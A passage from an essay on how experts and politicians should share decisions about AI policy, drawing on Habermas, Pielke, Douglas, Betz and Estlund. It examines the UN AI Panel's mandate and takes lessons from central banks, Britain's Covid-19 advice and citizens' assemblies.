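Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registers of advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United Kingdom and the United States had adopted one each. Casper and colleagues may underestimate how burdensome some measures are. Registering a model takes a little paperwork, but an independent risk assessment could delay a release for weeks, which would make a process rule work much like a substantive one.

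The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani, with a larger group, has since asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harms afterwards and protect outside researchers from legal threats. The group also favours "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance what it will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on such a rule. The remaining dispute is mainly about how strong the evidence must be before a government restricts or forbids something, and the answer depends on whether one would rather risk restricting something harmless or allowing something harmful.

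### Models of how experts and politicians should work together

In 1963 the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas described three ways science and politics can combine. In the decisionist model, politicians choose the goals and experts only supply the means. In the technocratic model, experts work out what the situation requires and politicians have little left to do but approve it. Habermas criticised this kind of government by scientific experts and bureaucrats, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*. In the pragmatist model, which he preferred, each side questions the other. Experts may show that a goal is unattainable, politicians may ask for an option nobody has studied, and public discussion informs both.

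Sager (2007), in *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance*, tested these models on alcohol prevention in the Swiss cantons, which are largely free to design their own programmes. Cantons where administrators dominated had the broadest and most suitable policies on paper, but those where either scientists or politicians had a strong influence delivered more in practice. Cantons with a dominant administration and close ties to scientists did best overall. Sager called the study exploratory, and it measured policies and services rather than whether people drank less. Still, the results suggest that theories of "science and politics" overlook much of the work officials do.

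Pielke's book is about the individual scientist's choice of role. Suppose a minister is thinking of using AI to sort benefit claims:

- A pure scientist publishes research on the error rates of such systems and takes no part in the decision.
- A science arbiter answers the minister's factual questions, such as how often this system fails.
- An issue advocate argues for one choice, for example that the minister should not buy the system.
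- An honest broker sets out several choices, such as buying it, waiting a year, or having staff check every refusal, and explains what each would probably lead to.

Pielke considers all four roles legitimate but objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which a scientist argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. Readers then cannot tell which parts of the advice they may reject without rejecting the evidence.

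### Value judgements inside the estimate

All these models assume that experts can keep their own values out of their factual findings. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that they often cannot, because they have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim.

Douglas's best-known example is whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer at low doses. Scientists have to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model with a safe threshold and one without. Each choice makes one kind of error more likely. If they wrongly find dioxins dangerous, governments will shut down useful businesses for nothing, and if they wrongly find them safe, people will get cancer. The data don't determine which error is worse, so she thinks that responsible scientists have to make a moral judgement. In the ractopamine dispute, experts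 read much the same evidence and disagreed over whether a study of six men was enough.

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, accepts that this argument works if scientists must give a plain yes or no, but argues that they can instead report a range, run several models, or make their assumptions explicit, as in "if one accepts this rate of error, then dioxins are dangerous above this dose". Readers can then apply their own values. Betz cites the IPCC as a body that already reports findings in this way.

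Douglas had anticipated the reply, writing that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong and that deciding the remaining doubt is too small to mention is again a moral judgement. Betz answers that experts can hedge findings until they are as safe as facts nobody questions, such as that coal burns. Critics reply that this would leave very little useful advice. Experts could be nearly certain that AI will eliminate somewhere between none and half of all office jobs, but no ministry could plan with that range. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* also disputes Betz's main example, arguing that the IPCC does not avoid the need to "translate" claims.

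Both sides are partly right. In the worked example, a range of 1% to 5% leaves the ministers much more room to decide than the word "safe" would. But the experts still chose which studies to include and how unlikely a value had to be for them to leave it out. If a more cautious team had reported 0.2% to 12%, even the minister who puts *L* at 400 million would have had reason to hesitate. Hedging reduces the influence of experts' values but doesn't remove it, so experts should also explain how they chose the limits of the range.

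### Does the UN AI Panel already prescribe?

The UN AI Panel has to inform policy without recommending it. Journalists repeatedly questioned this limit at the launch. One asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Another asked whether describing a problem was enough, given how little the IPCC's early descriptions had achieved. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different, and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said governments could discuss preferences at the Global Dialogue, and scientists were free to campaign elsewhere.

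That is close to the decisionist model, and keeping to it was difficult. Bengio said it was his role to warn that AI might soon accelerate its own development and "we're not ready". Ressa called for governments with courage. Asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, Bengio joked that the journalist wanted a recommendation, then said that research outside the leading companies needed more investment. At one point Ressa said mid-answer that she was not speaking as a Panel chair, a change of role that few people who saw a clip would have noticed.

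Experts can warn governments about a risk without deciding how to respond, just as a doctor who says that a lump may be cancer has judged that the patient would want to know but has not chosen the treatment. The Panel's choice of topics also involves judgment but leaves policy decisions to governments. According to the United Nations, the Panel covered "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, and it plans briefs on child safety and the environment, among other subjects. Those choices direct governments' attention, and a different group might have chosen differently. But no report can include all the research, and the Panel can meet the objection by explaining how it chose.

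A few sentences in the report go further. A passage on poorer countries states, without any condition, that "proactive investment is needed", which is a recommendation. One page later, on AI's neglect of most of the world's languages, the report states that "inclusion requires targeted investment". This is a conditional finding of the kind Betz recommends, because a government that doesn't want inclusion can accept it and spend nothing. The Panel also starts from the premise that the UN is the foremost global forum for risks of this scale, and later calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. The American government rejects that premise, and no research on AI could prove it.

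A small part of the report is already prescriptive. The Panel could fix most of this by adding the missing condition to each prescriptive sentence.

The Panel could also do more within its mandate. Ressa told the journalists that it provides "the evidence and the options", but the report mostly names possible measures without comparing them. On testing before release, it could have described national testing, a shared international laboratory and the present voluntary system, along with what each would cost and who could refuse to cooperate. The Panel would then have been an honest broker without choosing for anyone. The main obstacle is that the Panel found little evidence on which measures work.

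### Why not let the experts decide?

Knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone the right to impose it. The philosopher David Estlund makes this point in *Democratic Authority* (2008) by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Experts may understand the consequences of a decision better than ministers do, and their values affect their advice anyway, but this does not entitle them to make the decision. A neighbour who knows more about nutrition may advise a family on its meals but may not decide what it eats.

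Estlund adds that political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, but they will not agree on who the experts are. A test for choosing experts might also favour one class or outlook without anyone noticing. He does not conclude that all opinions are equally good. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, through a procedure that everyone can accept.

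Uninformed voters impose their mistakes on others, as defenders of rule by the knowledgeable point out, but voters can remove a government whose mistakes they dislike. A council of experts with its own authority would have less reason to notice when it weighed a loss differently from the people who would suffer it.

Estlund's objection does not rule out delegation, in which elected authorities lend a limited power and can take it back. Central banks are the best case for delegation. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates for a short boom, even though everyone would be better off if it could promise not to. In 1997 the British government therefore let the Bank of England set interest rates. Ministers still set the inflation target, a committee of nine chooses the rate, and the governor must write a public letter if inflation misses the target by more than one percentage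 point.

Alesina and Summers (1993) compared rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear loss of growth or employment. The economist Adam Posen objected that countries whose financial industries dislike inflation may choose both independent central banks and low inflation. The evidence is therefore suggestive, but central bank independence has the clear advantage that anyone can look up the inflation rate and see whether the bank has done its job.

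Parliaments could delegate some AI decisions much as they delegate monetary policy to central banks. A parliament could decide that no company may release a model above a certain level of risk without proven safeguards, and leave an independent regulator to judge whether a particular model qualifies. This would protect the judgement from lobbying and allow faster action than a parliament can take. But how much power a parliament can properly delegate depends on how clearly it can state the goal, and AI has no equivalent of the inflation rate. A regulator given a vague goal such as "safe AI" would end up choosing the acceptable level of risk itself.

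### Britain's Covid-19 advice

In the spring of 2020, British ministers repeatedly said they were "following the science", which came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). SAGE's scientists could estimate infections and deaths under different restrictions, but they could not determine how many months of closed schools or lost income a given number of lives was worth.

Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the UK Covid-19 inquiry that he at first welcomed the government's phrase "following the science" as a sign of respect for science. He soon came to see the phrase as "a millstone round our necks". It made scientists seem responsible for ministers' decisions and made it harder for ministers to explain their other reasons.

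In its November 2025 report on political decision-making, the inquiry judged the response "too little, too late" and cited modelling suggesting that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. That estimate depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. The inquiry also found that SAGE had given good advice very quickly, but that the government had limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. In terms of the worked example, ministers asked for *p* without saying how they weighed *L* and *C*.

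The slogan was even less accurate that autumn. On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed five measures for immediate consideration, including a short lockdown (a "circuit breaker"). Ministers adopted one of them, advice to work from home, and added measures of their own, such as closing pubs at 10 p.m. The public did not learn what SAGE had advised until the government published the minutes three weeks later. England entered a second lockdown on 5 November. The inquiry thought this lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if ministers had acted earlier.

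Ministers were entitled to give more weight to jobs and businesses than SAGE's list implied. If they had said so in September, voters and parliament could have judged that choice. The government had also subsidised restaurant meals in August, and its chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, told the inquiry that scientists had not been consulted before the subsidy was announced.

The advisers also had their own values. Whitty told the inquiry that he had worried more than some colleagues about how restrictions would affect poor people and those living alone. That concern was reasonable, but it belongs on the *C* side of the calculation, and ministers should have been able to see it separately from the forecasts.

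### Procedures that keep the roles apart

#### Published options

Since 1986 a Dutch government institute, the CPB, has calculated the economic effects of parties' election programmes. Parties submit their plans voluntarily, and the institute publishes the results side by side without choosing a winner. Voters can see, for example, that one plan produces more jobs and another less debt.

Critics complain that parties design policies to score well in the institute's models, and that effects the models leave out get less attention. Participation is also voluntary, and Geert Wilders's PVV, which won the 2023 election, did not submit its programme. The Dutch experience shows that experts can compare options for decades without taking the decision away from politicians, but it is much weaker evidence that the comparisons improve what governments do. A panel on AI that tried this would need to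 publish its assumptions and should include at least one option it expects its members to dislike.

#### Recorded reasons for rejecting advice

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an independent committee that recommends five-year limits on the country's emissions. Ministers may propose a different limit, but they must publish their reasons. They set the first six limits at the levels the committee recommended. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) found that members of parliament from different parties used the committee's analysis in debates. No one knows what ministers would have done without the duty to explain, and accepting a distant target is easier than carrying out the policies required to meet it.

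A duty to give reasons is a light burden and leaves the decision with the minister. It could become a formality if "we considered the advice carefully" counted as a reason. In a useful statement, the minister would say whether they doubt the evidence, weigh the harm differently or think the measure impractical, because each reason calls for a different reply. The ministers and officials responsible for Robodebt would have found the scheme harder to defend if they had had to publish such a statement. The EU could add the same duty to its AI rules, requiring the Commission to explain any decision not to act on a qualified alert.

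#### Minority views

The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted. Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) found that these votes helped predict later changes in interest rates, so the minority's views contained information that the decision alone did not. The Covid inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that Britain's advisers before the pandemic had lacked enough freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" had often undermined their advice. It recommended "red teams" of outsiders to challenge plans and evidence.

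Ressa described the UN AI Panel's report as "the minimum we all agree on", but its disclaimer says that members need not endorse every point. The panel could clear this up by adding a short note after each disputed finding, giving the number of dissenters and their reasons. Companies may quote a lone dissenter to make a strong finding look doubtful, as the tobacco industry might have done. Publishing the numbers reduces this risk because readers can tell one objection from 15.

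#### Citizens' assemblies

None of these measures shows how the public would weigh a loss. A government can try to find out through a citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, hear experts, discuss the subject and vote on recommendations.

Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those voting supported access for any reason, up to some point in pregnancy. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Given the similar figures, the assembly's views seem to have been fairly close to the public's, although the two votes were on different questions and public opinion was already changing.

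In an experiment by Fishkin and colleagues (2021), 523 American voters spent a long weekend discussing divisive policies, and the Republicans and Democrats among them moved closer together compared with a control group. People who agree to give up a weekend may be more open to persuasion than those who refuse, and the organisers have some influence over the result because they choose the briefing material and the experts.

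Governments can also ignore an assembly's proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 French citizens "without filter", but rejected or weakened many of them. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work.

For AI, an assembly would be most useful if it had a narrow question about values and a firm promise that the minister would reply. Its members could not estimate the chance that a medical system will fail, but over several weekends they could hear the experts' range of estimates, consider what patients would lose from a year's delay and what they would suffer in a failure, and say how they would weigh the two. The minister would still decide, but would have to explain to the assembly any decision to weigh them differently.
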